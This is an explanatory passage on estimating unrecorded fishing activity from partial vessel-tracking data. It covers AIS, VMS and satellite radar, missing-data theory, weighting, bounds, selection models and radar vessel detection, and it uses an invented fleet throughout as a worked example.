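# Estimating unmonitored activity from partial monitoring data

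## Tracked vessels, untracked vessels and what an estimate must supply

Estimating unmonitored activity means working out how much of an activity goes unrecorded when a monitoring system covers only some participants. Industrial fishing is a useful example because researchers have published their data, their methods and a fair number of their errors.

Global Fishing Watch's *Datasets and Code* documents a widely used public map of fishing. The non-profit uses position reports broadcast by ships to identify where vessels appear to be fishing, and the map shows the fishing hours for any stretch of sea. A vessel that sends no reports adds nothing to those hours, so an empty patch can mean that nobody fished there or that the vessels fishing there weren't broadcasting. A fisheries ministry that wants the total must therefore estimate how much the map leaves out. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive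 industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about three-quarters of the industrial fishing vessels it mapped were untracked.

A vessel is tracked if its position appears in public tracking data and untracked otherwise. Many untracked vessels break no rules.

### AIS, VMS and satellite radar

The public map is based mainly on data from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a shipboard radio device that broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed to prevent collisions. According to *AIS transponders*, published by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, the device is compulsory on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on domestic voyages, and all passenger ships. A ship's flag state, the country that registers it, may grant exemptions.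 In December 2004, when the requirement took full effect, an IMO committee condemned the publication of AIS data on the web as a danger to ships and ports.

Most fishing boats are too small for the IMO thresholds, but some governments require AIS on smaller vessels. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2842* (2023) requires it on the Union's own fishing vessels above 15 metres.

AIS records a vessel's name and positions, but not whether it is fishing. Global Fishing Watch uses a model to label each position as fishing or not fishing, based on the vessel's speed, the water depth, the distance from shore and similar features, and then adds up the time for the positions labelled as fishing. *Apparent fishing effort (AIS)* describes the result as a prediction, which can include searching for fish and preparing gear as well as hauling it. A vessel that slows down and turns for some other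 reason can also be counted as fishing. Even the monitored part of a total therefore contains some model error.

Governments also track vessels through their own vessel monitoring systems (VMS), whose devices report only to a government centre. Under European Union rules, each member state collects the positions of vessels flying its flag wherever they sail, and automatically shares them with any other member state whose waters a vessel enters. Countries outside the Union receive these positions only if an agreement or the rules of a regional fisheries body provide for it. The tracking requirement extends to vessels under 12 metres from January 2028, although member states may exempt some boats under 9 metres until the end of 2029. Outsiders see little of the data, and Global Fishing Watch can show VMS data only for countries that have signed an agreement to share them.

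Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) can detect vessels without their cooperation. A satellite sends radar pulses towards the sea and records the echo, and a hull appears as a bright spot against the water, even at night or through cloud. The image gives the vessel's position and rough length at one instant. It doesn't show the vessel's name, flag, track or type, so analysts have to infer the type from its length and surroundings. Paolo and colleagues used images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites, which together passed over coastal waters roughly every six days. They studied a little over 15% of the ocean, where more than three-quarters of industrial activity takes place. They excluded the kilometre of water nearest the coast, and the radar, with a resolution of about 20 metres, missed most vessels shorter than 15 metres.

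AIS thus tracks a minority of vessels for months, while radar detects a much larger share but only for a moment at a time. Neither can replace the other, and most methods for estimating untracked fishing combine them.

### Four reasons for absence

A vessel can be absent from the public data because no rule required it to carry a tracking device, the crew switched the device off, reception failed, or the data holder keeps the data private. An analyst who treats these cases alike will apply the wrong method to at least some of the missing activity.

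Vessels that were not required to carry a tracking device are missing from the data entirely. This is usual for small boats, and the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) report *Bringing safety and insurance to small-scale fishers who feed the world* (2026) gives a figure of about 2.6 million fishing vessels under 12 metres. Industrial vessels can fall outside the rules too. The analyst has to count untracked vessels another way, then infer their activity from vessels that broadcast. But the two groups differ. AIS is used mainly by vessels over 24 metres that work further from shore, as Global Fishing Watch notes, and the vessels that broadcast come mostly from richer countries. Off Bangladesh, where Paolo and colleagues found almost no publicly tracked vessels, there is hardly any local tracking data from which to infer what the others do.

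When a crew switches AIS off, the vessel's track breaks off in one place and resumes in another. The vessel has already been counted, so adding it to a radar count of unknown vessels would count it twice. The estimate must instead supply what the vessel did during the gap, and the length of the gap limits how much that can be. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, found switching off more common near pirate activity, on productive grounds that a captain might want to hide from competitors, and in places where vessels could be crossing a border or transferring catch without permission. Some of this is lawful. European rules, for instance, let a master turn AIS off when the crew is in imminent danger, provided that the master reports it. But the captain chooses the moment in all these cases, so the vessel's activity during the gap may differ from its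 activity while tracked. Filling the gap with the vessel's usual rate of fishing would underestimate its fishing if the captain is hiding a rich ground and overestimate it if the captain is hurrying through dangerous water.

Failed reception depends less on anyone's intentions. The device broadcasts, but no satellite is overhead, messages from many ships collide in crowded water, or the signal is too weak, which happens more with the Class B devices that smaller vessels carry. Because the loss depends largely on place and equipment, an analyst can measure how well receivers perform in each area and correct for it. Without that correction, vessels that were broadcasting can be counted as untracked. Paolo and colleagues caution that many of the apparently untracked cargo and energy vessels in Asia may have been broadcasting in areas of poor satellite reception. Reception also changes over time.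 Around 2022 Global Fishing Watch began to receive messages from receivers on board ships, which improved its reception, especially around China and Southeast Asia. Recorded fishing there can therefore rise even if actual fishing does not.

When the data are private, the figure that the analyst wants may already exist on a government server. Estimation is then a substitute for access, and a modest release, such as one fleet's data for one year or a national total without any tracks, could be more useful than a better model. Off Alaska, for example, Welch and colleagues found a cluster of suspected switch-offs among American trawlers. The trawlers disappeared from the public record, but the United States authorities still follow them by VMS, which a vessel cannot legally disable. Whether a vessel counts as unmonitored therefore depends on whose data are used.

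These cases are hard to tell apart because a gap in AIS data looks much the same whatever caused it. *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems* (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018) lists crowded airwaves, poor equipment and deliberate disabling as the basic causes of gaps, and treats distinguishing them as a critical task. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that gaps hid between 6% and 19% of the activity of AIS-equipped fishing vessels, and that deliberate disabling accounted for only 11–16% of the hidden activity. But American vessels dominate that region, and the proportions could be quite different where fleets are less closely managed.

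### How many vessels, how many hours, and where

People who ask how much fishing goes unseen may want the number of unseen vessels, the hours they fish, or the places where they fish. An estimate of one of these is often a poor answer for someone who wants another.

Even a count of vessels can mean either the number at sea or the number that exist. Paolo and colleagues estimate that about 63,300 vessels of all kinds were present in their study area at any given moment. The number that exist is larger, because some vessels are in port. If every boat in a fleet spent half its time in port, the fleet would be twice the number that radar found on an average day.

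Estimating fishing hours requires knowing how long a vessel stays out and how much of that time it spends fishing, which a single image cannot show. A share of vessels does not convert into a share of hours, because untracked vessels may be smaller and make shorter trips. Published comparisons sometimes mix the two units. In AIS data, European countries on the Mediterranean have more than ten times the fishing hours of African ones, whereas radar detections of fishing vessels are fairly balanced between north and south. Missing trackers in the south probably explain most of that contrast, but it compares hours with vessels. Southern boats might fish fewer hours each, so the detections alone do not show that fishing effort is balanced.

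An estimate can get the total right and the locations wrong, which makes it of little use to a coastguard deciding where to send a patrol boat. If an analyst knew that three-quarters of the vessels were untracked and multiplied the public map by four, all the extra fishing would appear where tracked vessels already work. Europe and Asia look comparable in AIS data alone, and still would after the multiplication, but Asia has about 70% of the fishing vessels that radar detects. Earlier research had drawn attention to illicit fishing east of North Korea, but Paolo and colleagues found that most of the undisclosed fishing was on the western side of the peninsula.

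### Notation and the order of the work

A little notation keeps these quantities separate. Let $i$ stand for one unit in the population, usually a vessel over a year. Then $Y_i$ is its activity, such as hours of fishing; $R_i$ is 1 if the unit is monitored and 0 if it is not; and $X_i$ stands for its recorded characteristics, such as length, type of gear, flag and distance from shore. The total is

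$$T=\sum_i Y_i=\sum_{i:\,R_i=1}Y_i+\sum_{i:\,R_i=0}Y_i .$$

The sum over monitored units can be calculated from the data, with some error from the model that labels positions as fishing. Only the sum over unmonitored units has to be estimated. It equals $N_0\,\bar{Y}_0$, where $N_0$ is the number of unmonitored units and $\bar{Y}_0$ is their average activity. A count of unseen vessels estimates $N_0$, but estimating their fishing hours also requires $\bar{Y}_0$. A map requires a separate estimate of the unmonitored sum for each patch of sea.

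In a hypothetical fleet of 100 vessels, 25 are tracked and fish 2,000 hours a year each, while the other 75 are untracked and fish 1,000 hours each. The tracked vessels contribute 50,000 hours and the untracked ones 75,000, so the true total is 125,000. Tracking covers 25% of the vessels but 40% of the hours. An analyst who counts the untracked vessels correctly but assumes they fish as many hours each as the tracked ones would estimate 200,000 hours, which is 60% too high.

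AIS data alone cannot determine $N_0$ or $\bar{Y}_0$, because the recorded tracks would be the same whether 75 or 7,500 untracked vessels were at sea. A vessel whose crew switches off its AIS device for two days is still monitored for most of the year, so it makes more sense to let $i$ stand for a vessel-hour than for a vessel.

The same problem arises for AI computing power. Here a unit is a cluster of chips or a data centre, and $Y$ is its computing capacity. Public records include some clusters but miss most. Owners may have no duty to report a site, or may keep it secret for commercial or other reasons. Estimating the total again means adding an estimate of the undocumented capacity to the documented capacity.

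In either field the work goes in roughly this order:

1. Define the target and the population. World fleet figures alone range widely: Global Fishing Watch uses 3.3 million vessels, FAO's *Estimate of the global fleet and its regional distribution* implies about 4 million (2.5 million with engines, making up 62% of the fleet), and Lanka Business Online's *Asia drives global aquatic production to record high, powered by aquaculture expansion* reports an FAO figure of 4.7 million for 2024. Industrial vessels are a far smaller population than any of these, and a percentage untracked means little until the reader knows which fleet it refers to.
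2. Find a second source that does not depend on the tracker, such as radar images or a vessel register. It has to supply $N_0$, or something close to it, and preferably some of $X$ for the unmonitored units.
3. Choose the linking assumption, which is the rule that carries knowledge from monitored units to unmonitored ones. One candidate is that vessels of the same length and gear in the same waters fish the same hours on average. The tracking data cannot confirm it, since $Y$ is missing for exactly the vessels in question.
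4. Estimate the unmonitored sum and add it to the observed one.
5. Test the result, for instance by hiding some known tracks and predicting them, or by comparing the estimate with VMS data that a government later releases. Hidden tracks are the weaker test, because they come from vessels that did broadcast.
6. Report a range that shows how far the answer moves under other defensible linking assumptions. Sampling error belongs in it too, but with millions of radar detections it may well be the smaller part.

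## The assumptions that allow inference from monitored to unmonitored activity

Take an invented fleet of 1,000 fishing vessels. The 300 tracked vessels fish an average of 1,000 hours a year each, and a vessel register shows that another 700 exist but not what they do. The recorded total is 300,000 hours, and the average over the whole fleet is

$$E[Y]=E[Y\mid R=1]\,P(R=1)+E[Y\mid R=0]\,P(R=0).$$

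The tracks and the register provide three of the four quantities on the right (1,000 hours, 0.3 and 0.7), but not $E[Y\mid R=0]$, the average among untracked vessels. The recorded tracks would be identical whether those vessels all stayed in port or all fished 3,000 hours. Manski (2003) concludes more generally in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* that no evidence from observed cases can refute an assumption made only about the unobserved ones.

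Simple scaling multiplies 1,000 vessels by 1,000 hours each to get 1,000,000 hours. Of those, 700,000 depend on the assumption that untracked vessels fish as much as tracked ones.

### Rubin's three cases

Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on why the 700 vessels are missing from the data. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) established when an analyst can ignore the process that causes missing data, and statisticians now distinguish three cases derived from that work.

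Data are missing completely at random if a vessel's chance of being tracked depends neither on its characteristics nor on its activity:

$$\Pr(R=1\mid X,Y)=\Pr(R=1).$$

If a ministry assigned trackers to vessels by lottery and every owner accepted, the tracked vessels would be a random sample of the fleet. Scaling their activity up to the size of the fleet would then give the correct total, apart from sampling error.

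Data are missing at random if the chance of being tracked may vary with recorded characteristics but, among vessels alike on those characteristics, does not vary with activity:

$$\Pr(R=1\mid X,Y)=\Pr(R=1\mid X).$$

The name "missing at random" misleads many readers, because the gaps can follow a clear pattern. For example, insurers might require trackers on most large vessels but few small ones. The data would still be missing at random if, among vessels of the same size, carrying a tracker was unrelated to hours fished.

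Data are missing not at random if activity affects the chance of being tracked even among vessels with the same $X$. A captain who switches off the tracker because the fishing is good creates this kind of gap.

The middle case matters most in practice because of what follows from it. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(Y\mid X,R=0)=P(Y\mid X)\,\frac{\Pr(R=0\mid X,Y)}{\Pr(R=0\mid X)},$$

and when data are missing at random the fraction equals 1. Untracked vessels then have the same distribution of hours as tracked vessels with the same $X$, so an analyst can learn about one group from the other. This is the assumption of ignorable missingness. The word "ignorable" has caused trouble of its own: Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, warn that practitioners may read it as a licence to forget that anything is missing. They also found that statisticians had used "missing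 at random" for two different conditions, one about the pattern of gaps that actually occurred and a stronger one about every pattern that could have occurred.

An analyst can rule out that the data are missing completely at random by showing that size predicts which vessels are tracked. But Carpenter and Smuk, in *Missing data*, stress that no test on the data can definitively separate missing at random from missing not at random, since that would require knowing the activity of the untracked vessels. They recommend starting from the assumption of missing at random and then checking how far the conclusions change under other plausible assumptions. Such checks used to be rare, and only 21% of the 71 medical papers in a review they cite reported one.

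### Predicting and weighting

Suppose the register also records size. Of the 300 large vessels in the fleet, 200 are tracked and average 1,200 hours. Of the 700 small ones, 100 are tracked and average 600 hours. The 300 tracked vessels still average 1,000 hours, but large vessels are over-represented among them. Two standard methods correct for this if missingness is ignorable given size.

One is to predict each untracked vessel's hours from its characteristics and add the predictions to the recorded total:

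$$\hat T_{\text{pred}}=\sum_{i:\,R_i=1}Y_i+\sum_{i:\,R_i=0}\hat m(X_i),$$

where $\hat m(x)$ is the average activity of monitored vessels with characteristics $x$, usually from a regression. The 100 untracked large vessels get 1,200 hours each and the 600 untracked small ones get 600, so the estimate is $300{,}000+120{,}000+360{,}000=780{,}000$ hours.

The other is to let each tracked vessel stand for several vessels like itself. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, developed the estimator for surveys whose designers choose the sampling probabilities:

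$$\hat T_{\text{weight}}=\sum_{i:\,R_i=1}\frac{Y_i}{\pi(X_i)},\qquad \pi(x)=\Pr(R=1\mid X=x).$$

Two-thirds of large vessels are tracked, so each tracked one counts 1.5 times. One-seventh of small vessels are tracked, so each tracked one counts 7 times. The total is again $200\times1{,}200\times1.5+100\times600\times7=780{,}000$.

The two methods agree here because size is the only characteristic and it has only two values. When the characteristics include length, gear, age and home port, an analyst has to fit a model. Prediction then needs a good model of fishing hours. Weighting needs a good model of which vessels carry a tracker, because no survey design set the probabilities $\pi(x)$ for a fishing fleet. A tracked vessel with an estimated probability of 1% counts as a hundred vessels. If the two totals differ a lot, at least one of the models is probably wrong, but agreement is little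 evidence that the missingness is ignorable, since both methods assume it.

A common variant of prediction copies values instead of averaging them. In one of its main household surveys, the US Census Bureau fills in missing answers with those of a respondent of similar age, race and sex, a method known as hot-deck imputation. Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, objects that the Bureau's documentation gives no evidence that the copied answers resemble the missing ones. He is equally critical of multiple imputation, which fills in the missing values many times using random draws. Repetition better approximates whatever the analyst has assumed about the missing values, but it doesn't make the assumption true. Carpenter and Smuk are much more favorable to multiple imputation, partly because an analyst can rerun it under different assumptions. The two positions are closer than they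 sound, because Manski's criticism applies mainly to analysts who run it only once, assuming the values are missing at random.

### Overlap, transportability and equal measurement

The estimate of 780,000 hours depends on overlap as well as ignorable missingness. Overlap means that every kind of untracked vessel has some tracked counterpart, so that $\pi(x)>0$ wherever there are untracked vessels. Suppose that 250 of the 700 small vessels are under 12 metres and that none of these is tracked. The 100 tracked small vessels can then represent only the 450 longer ones, each counting 4.5 times, and weighting gives $360{,}000+270{,}000=630{,}000$ hours, a total that leaves out the smallest boats. This gap does not show up in prediction, because a regression of hours on length gives a figure for a 9-metre boat even if the data contain none, by extending the line beyond the vessels it was fitted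 to. If the 250 boats fish 200 hours each and the longer small vessels fish 600, the fleet total is 680,000 hours.

Overlap fails in the waters off Bangladesh, where almost no vessels are publicly tracked. Overlap is easier to test than ignorable missingness, because an analyst who knows the lengths and locations of untracked vessels can check whether tracked vessels exist at each length and location.

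When overlap fails, analysts usually borrow a relationship from another population, and so rely on transportability. For example, a model fitted to a well-tracked European fleet to predict hours from vessel length might be used to estimate hours for an untracked fleet across the Mediterranean. A 14-metre trawler in the second fleet may face different fuel prices, weather and closed seasons, and may return to land its catch every evening. The model can fit the European data almost perfectly and still be far off for the second fleet, and testing it on more European vessels would not reveal the error. A later section discusses a Mediterranean trawling model that borrows a relationship in this way.

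The same applies over time. If the 600 hours for small vessels came from a year with cheap fuel, applying them to a year with expensive fuel could overstate the total even if the fleet hadn't changed.

Equal measurement requires that an hour of fishing mean the same thing for both groups and that the recorded hours be right. Suppose satellites miss more of the signals from small vessels, so the data capture only 80% of those vessels' fishing. The recorded 600 hours then correspond to 750 actual hours, and the fleet total rises from 780,000 to 885,000. Neither estimator can detect this error, because it is already in $Y$. What counts as an hour of fishing also depends on the gear. A trawler fishes for as long as its net is in the water, whereas a boat that sets pots may leave them for a day and go home, so a model trained on trawlers would measure something different when applied to pot boats.

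### Bounds and a sensitivity parameter

An analyst who trusts none of these assumptions can still say something. If no vessel can fish more than $K$ hours a year, the untracked ones fish between nothing and $K$ hours each, so

$$\sum_{R_i=1}Y_i\;\le\;T\;\le\;\sum_{R_i=1}Y_i+N_0K .$$

These are Manski's bounds, expressed for a total. With a ceiling of 3,000 hours, the fleet fishes between 300,000 and 2,400,000 hours. Any figure in that range fits the data, including the simple scaling estimate of 1,000,000 and the size-adjusted estimate of 780,000.

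The bounds are valid only if the register's count of 700 untracked vessels is right, the tracked hours were recorded correctly, and no untracked vessel exceeded the ceiling. Every 100 vessels missing from the register would add 300,000 hours to the upper bound. The only ceiling that requires no knowledge of fishing is the 8,760 hours in a year, which would raise the upper bound to more than 6.4 million hours. More tracking data on the same 300 vessels would not narrow the range.

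Bounds this wide are normal when so much data is missing. Manski gives the example of American survey data for 2001, in which income data were missing for 43.6% of interviewed families. With no assumption about the missing incomes, the family poverty rate could have been anywhere from 11.0% to 31.5%. The Census Bureau's imputations gave 14.6%, which may well have been close to the truth, but the recorded incomes alone provide no reason to prefer it to any other figure in that range.

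Fairly modest assumptions can narrow the range a lot. If small vessels never exceed 1,500 hours, the upper bound falls from 2,400,000 to 1,500,000 hours. If untracked vessels fish no more on average than tracked ones of the same size, it falls to 780,000. Many people would find the second assumption natural because small part-time boats are the most likely to lack trackers, but it would be wrong for a fleet whose busiest vessels have the most reason to avoid tracking. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

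In practice it is often more useful to put the doubtful assumption into a single number. Let $d$ be the average activity of untracked vessels divided by that of tracked ones. For the invented fleet,

$$T=300{,}000+700{,}000\,d .$$

Simple scaling sets $d=1$. The size-adjusted estimate implies a $d$ of about 0.69, and the bounds correspond to values from 0 to 3. Each change of 0.1 in $d$ moves the total by 70,000 hours, so analysts who disagree about the total can trace their disagreement to the value of $d$. The same approach works after adjusting for size, with $d$ now comparing untracked vessels with tracked ones of the same size. The total is then $300{,}000+480{,}000\,d$, and ignorable missingness means $d=1$. Varying $d$ from 0.5 to 1.5 gives totals from 540,000 to 1,020,000 hours.

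Evidence about $d$ has to come from outside the tracking data. A few kinds seem within reach:

- Radar can cap it. If an average of 80 of the 700 untracked vessels are at sea at any moment, each spends about 1,000 hours a year at sea, and it can't fish for longer than that. The original, unadjusted $d$ is then at most about 1. This needs satellite passes spread fairly over the day and the seasons, and a correction for vessels that the radar misses.
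- A government could release private tracking data for part of the fleet. If 200 of the 700 vessels turn out to fish 900 hours each, the recorded total rises to 480,000 and the bounds shrink to between 480,000 and 1,980,000.
- Landings and fuel sales can show whether a proposed $d$ is plausible. A value that implies more fuel than the ports sold is probably too high, although fuel bought at sea or abroad would weaken the check.
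- A ministry could put position loggers on a random sample of untracked vessels. Suppose that 50 of them average 650 hours, with a standard deviation of 400. Then $d$ is about 0.65, and a 95% interval for the fleet total runs from roughly 680,000 to 830,000.

The loggers are by far the most informative of these, and they involve only 50 vessels. But the sample has to stay random. If the owners who refuse a logger are those who fish most, the ministry will have the same selection bias it started with, in a smaller sample.

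### Why a large sample does not cure selection

Public tracking datasets contain enormous numbers of positions, and it is tempting to think that so much data must outweigh some unevenness in who is tracked. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why it usually doesn't. The gap between the average in the recorded part of a population and the average in the whole is

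$$\bar Y_{\text{recorded}}-\bar Y_{\text{all}}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,Y)}{f}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma .$$

Here $f$ is the share of the population recorded, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $Y$ across the whole population, and $\rho$ is the correlation between $Y$ and being recorded. The second step rewrites the covariance using the standard deviation of $R$, which is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. The formula is therefore exact however the data arose, provided the recorded values are correct.

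Suppose every large vessel in the invented fleet fishes exactly 1,200 hours and every small one exactly 600. The true average is then 780 hours, the standard deviation is 275, and the correlation between hours and being tracked is 0.52. The product $0.52\times1.53\times275$ is about 220 hours, which is the difference between the tracked average of 1,000 and the true average of 780. Averaging the hours of two vessels picked at random would give a smaller typical error than averaging the hours of all 300 tracked vessels.

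Enlarging the fleet makes the wrong estimate look more precise. The usual formula for sampling error, applied to the 300 tracked vessels, gives a 95% interval of about 1,000 ± 32 hours. If 30,000 of 100,000 vessels are tracked in the same proportions, the interval shrinks to ± 3 hours around the same wrong figure. Meng calls this the big data paradox. Collecting more positions from each tracked vessel doesn't raise $f$.

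Much smaller correlations can make estimates far less accurate in large populations. Meng estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large survey before the 2016 US election. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters (about 2.3 million people) would be about as accurate as answers from a simple random sample of 400. He could calculate the correlation only because the election revealed the true result. Everyone in a dataset has $R=1$, so the dataset contains no direct information about $\rho$.

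COVID-19 vaccination was another rare case in which large datasets could be compared with a known total. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with the count of first doses kept by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Survey | Responses | Main characteristics used for weighting | Error by mid-May 2021 |
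|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | age, gender | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | age, sex, education, race | 14 percentage points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | age, gender, education, race, income, region, in some waves party | 4.2 percentage points |

Both large surveys overestimated uptake. The intervals around the Facebook estimates were too narrow to see on a graph and did not contain the true figure. The small survey's 95% intervals contained it in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues calculate that the Facebook survey in April 2021 was no more accurate for national uptake than a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people.

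The weighting results are the most direct evidence on whether missingness was ignorable. The Facebook survey did not weight on education or race, and it under-represented less-vaccinated groups. But the Household Pulse weighted on both and was still more than ten points too high in late May, so people who answered must have differed from people who didn't in ways those characteristics did not capture. Bradley and colleagues suggest political party and rural residence as possible differences, although neither large survey collected party. They also reweighted the Axios-Ipsos data on age and gender alone, as the Facebook survey did. The estimate for one March wave was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for Facebook, which suggests that careful recruitment mattered more than weighting.

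Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, accept in *Big data, big problems* that it overestimated vaccination, but they dispute the wider lesson because they built it to detect local trends. By early May its state estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the CDC's. Even in late March, when its ranking of the states was close to its worst, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank them as well. They also argue that Meng's correlation is hard to interpret when some answers are false, since it then mixes selection with misreporting. Bradley and colleagues reply, in effect, that the survey trends were also unreliable, because both large surveys exaggerated how fast uptake rose.

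Reinhart and Tibshirani point out that a dataset can be bad for estimating totals but good for making comparisons, and the same may be true of vessel tracking data. A map that missed 60% of the fishing on every ground would still rank the grounds correctly. Such comparisons require the missing share to be about equal across grounds and stable from year to year, but coverage rules and satellite reception have both changed over time.

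Small samples can be inaccurate too. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the CDC figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys of vaccination in Germany with a benchmark and found a median error of 9.8 percentage points. Axios-Ipsos did better because it recruited from a random sample of addresses and supplied tablets to people without internet access. The random sample of loggers has the same advantage.

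### When vessels hide on purpose

The usual response to selection is to record more about each vessel, so that tracked and untracked vessels with the same $X$ are alike. This can work when vessels go untracked because of equipment, location or regulation, but it works much less well when they deliberately hide their activity.

Suppose a captain switches off the vessel's tracker whenever the expected penalty for being seen is greater than the cost of hiding. The penalty depends on what the vessel is doing, so $\Pr(R=1\mid X,Y)$ varies with $Y$ at every value of $X$. For example, two 20-metre trawlers with the same owner, gear and flag might be five kilometres from a closed area on the same day. Only one captain intends to enter, and that captain switches off the tracker. To make the two vessels comparable, $X$ would have to include the intention to enter, which is practically what the analyst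 is trying to estimate.

Suppose 60 of the 600 untracked small vessels in the invented fleet avoid tracking because they fish 2,000 hours a year in closed waters, while the other 540 average 600 hours, like their tracked counterparts. The true total is then 864,000 hours, but the size-adjusted estimate is still 780,000, and the tracked vessels' records contain no sign of the error. The wide bounds of 300,000 to 2,400,000 hours still contain the true total, but the supposedly cautious bound, which assumes that untracked vessels fish no more than tracked ones of the same size, now excludes it.

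Captains can also respond to the characteristics the analyst uses. If inspectors treat gaps near a reserve as suspicious, a captain can stop transmitting much earlier, so that the gap looks like one caused by poor reception in the open sea. A variable may therefore become less useful for explaining hiding once captains know that analysts use it.

Adding characteristics to try to make missingness ignorable also leaves fewer tracked vessels in each group. Six yes-or-no characteristics divide the fleet into 64 groups with fewer than five tracked vessels each, on average. Ten give 1,024 groups, more than there are vessels. Many groups will then contain no tracked vessel, particularly those in which everyone has a reason to hide, and overlap fails in those groups.

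### Selection models and what they assume

Estimation is still possible despite these problems. The bounds remain valid under deliberate hiding if the vessel count and the ceiling are right. Economists also have models in which a vessel's decision to be tracked can depend on its activity. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) treats selection as a correctable specification error in an ordinary regression.

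The model has two equations. A vessel is tracked if $w_i\gamma+u_i>0$, where $w_i$ contains recorded influences on tracking and $u_i$ stands for everything else. Its activity is $Y_i=x_i\beta+\varepsilon_i$, where $x_i$ contains recorded influences on fishing. Missingness is not ignorable when $u$ and $\varepsilon$ are correlated, for example because a captain's unrecorded skill both raises the catch and makes the captain keener to hide. If the two errors have a joint normal distribution, with $u$ scaled to a variance of 1, the average among tracked vessels is

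$$E[Y_i\mid R_i=1]=x_i\beta+r\,\sigma_\varepsilon\,\frac{\phi(w_i\gamma)}{\Phi(w_i\gamma)},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the errors, $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of $\varepsilon$, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The analyst first estimates $\gamma$ from which vessels are tracked, then calculates the fraction for each tracked vessel and includes it in the regression of hours on $x$. Its coefficient measures the selection. For untracked vessels the expected activity is $x_i\beta-r\sigma_\varepsilon\,\phi(w_i\gamma)/[1-\Phi(w_i\gamma)]$, and adding this up gives the missing hours.

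The invented fleet illustrates how much the estimate depends on $r$. We ignore size and assume the hours have a standard deviation of 400. With no correlation, the model reproduces simple scaling and gives 1,000,000 hours. The total falls to about 768,000 if tracked vessels tend to be busier than untracked ones ($r=0.5$), and rises to about 1,232,000 if they tend to be less busy ($r=-0.5$).

To estimate $r$ well, the analyst needs a variable in $w$ that affects whether a vessel is tracked but not how much it fishes. Vessel length is unsuitable because it affects both. Without such a variable, the estimate of $r$ depends on the exact shape of the normal distribution, which fishing hours are unlikely to follow because many boats record none and a few record a great many. A group of 60 vessels that hide for one specific reason also fits the model badly, because in the model the chance of hiding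 changes smoothly with activity across the whole fleet.

A suitable variable can help even without the normal distribution. Suppose the ministry had offered free trackers by lottery to the owners of 500 of the 1,000 vessels. Of these vessels, 250 are now tracked, compared with 50 of the other 500, and the tracked vessels in both groups average 1,000 hours. Because the lottery was random, the two halves of the fleet should have about the same true average. With the 3,000-hour ceiling, the data from the first half put that average between 500 and 2,000 hours, and the data from the second put it between 100 and 2,800. The average must fall within both ranges, so the fleet total is between 500,000 and 2,000,000 hours instead of between 300,000 and 2,400,000. Another advantage, Manski notes, is that the analyst would know the assumption of equal averages was false if the two ranges did not overlap.

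The lottery still assumes that carrying a tracker doesn't change how a vessel fishes. That assumption fails if a captain accepts a tracker and then stays out of closed waters, because the offer has reduced the fishing that the ministry wanted to measure. And if every owner with something to hide declines the offer, data from the tracked vessels can't be used to estimate how long those owners' vessels fish.

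## Counting untracked vessels with satellite radar

The invented fleet had a register that listed all 700 untracked vessels. Most seas have no register this complete, and a registered vessel may be in port or working in another ocean. Analysts can use satellite radar to count the vessels at sea when a satellite passes over, and so estimate $N_0$, the number of untracked vessels, at those times.

A program first picks out bright objects in the radar image. Analysts then work out where each broadcasting vessel was when the satellite took the image, pair those vessels with the bright objects, and count the unpaired objects as untracked vessels. Because radar misses some vessels, they also have to scale up this count. The pairing and scaling require the most judgment.

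### Finding vessels in the image

Rough water looks brighter to radar than calm water, so no single level of brightness indicates a vessel. Detection programs therefore compare each pixel with the water around it. Paolo and colleagues flagged a pixel as a possible vessel if

$$x>\mu+n\sigma,$$

where $x$ is the brightness of the pixel, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of brightness in the surrounding water, and $n$ is a threshold. A low threshold catches more small boats but also more waves. The Sentinel-1 images changed over the years, so the researchers set $n$ separately for each satellite in each of five periods, aiming each time to catch 60% of broadcasting vessels between 15 and 20 metres long. With a fixed threshold, small boats would have seemed to appear or vanish whenever the images changed.

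A neural network then checked each bright object and estimated its length, with a typical error of about 22 metres. Many bright objects are not vessels. Oil platforms and wind turbines stay in the same place from one image to the next, so the researchers could remove them, although this also removed vessels that had been at anchor for a long time. Large ships can produce faint copies of themselves a few kilometres away. Radar also misplaces moving objects, so a car on a fast coastal road can appear in the sea more than a kilometre away. Excluding the places where this could happen removed about 1% of detections.

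### Matching detections to broadcasting vessels

A vessel rarely sends an AIS message at the exact moment the satellite takes an image. Its nearest recorded position may be minutes or hours old, and at 7 knots a vessel covers about 24 kilometres in 112 minutes. Projecting its course forward in a straight line works badly for fishing vessels, which often turn.

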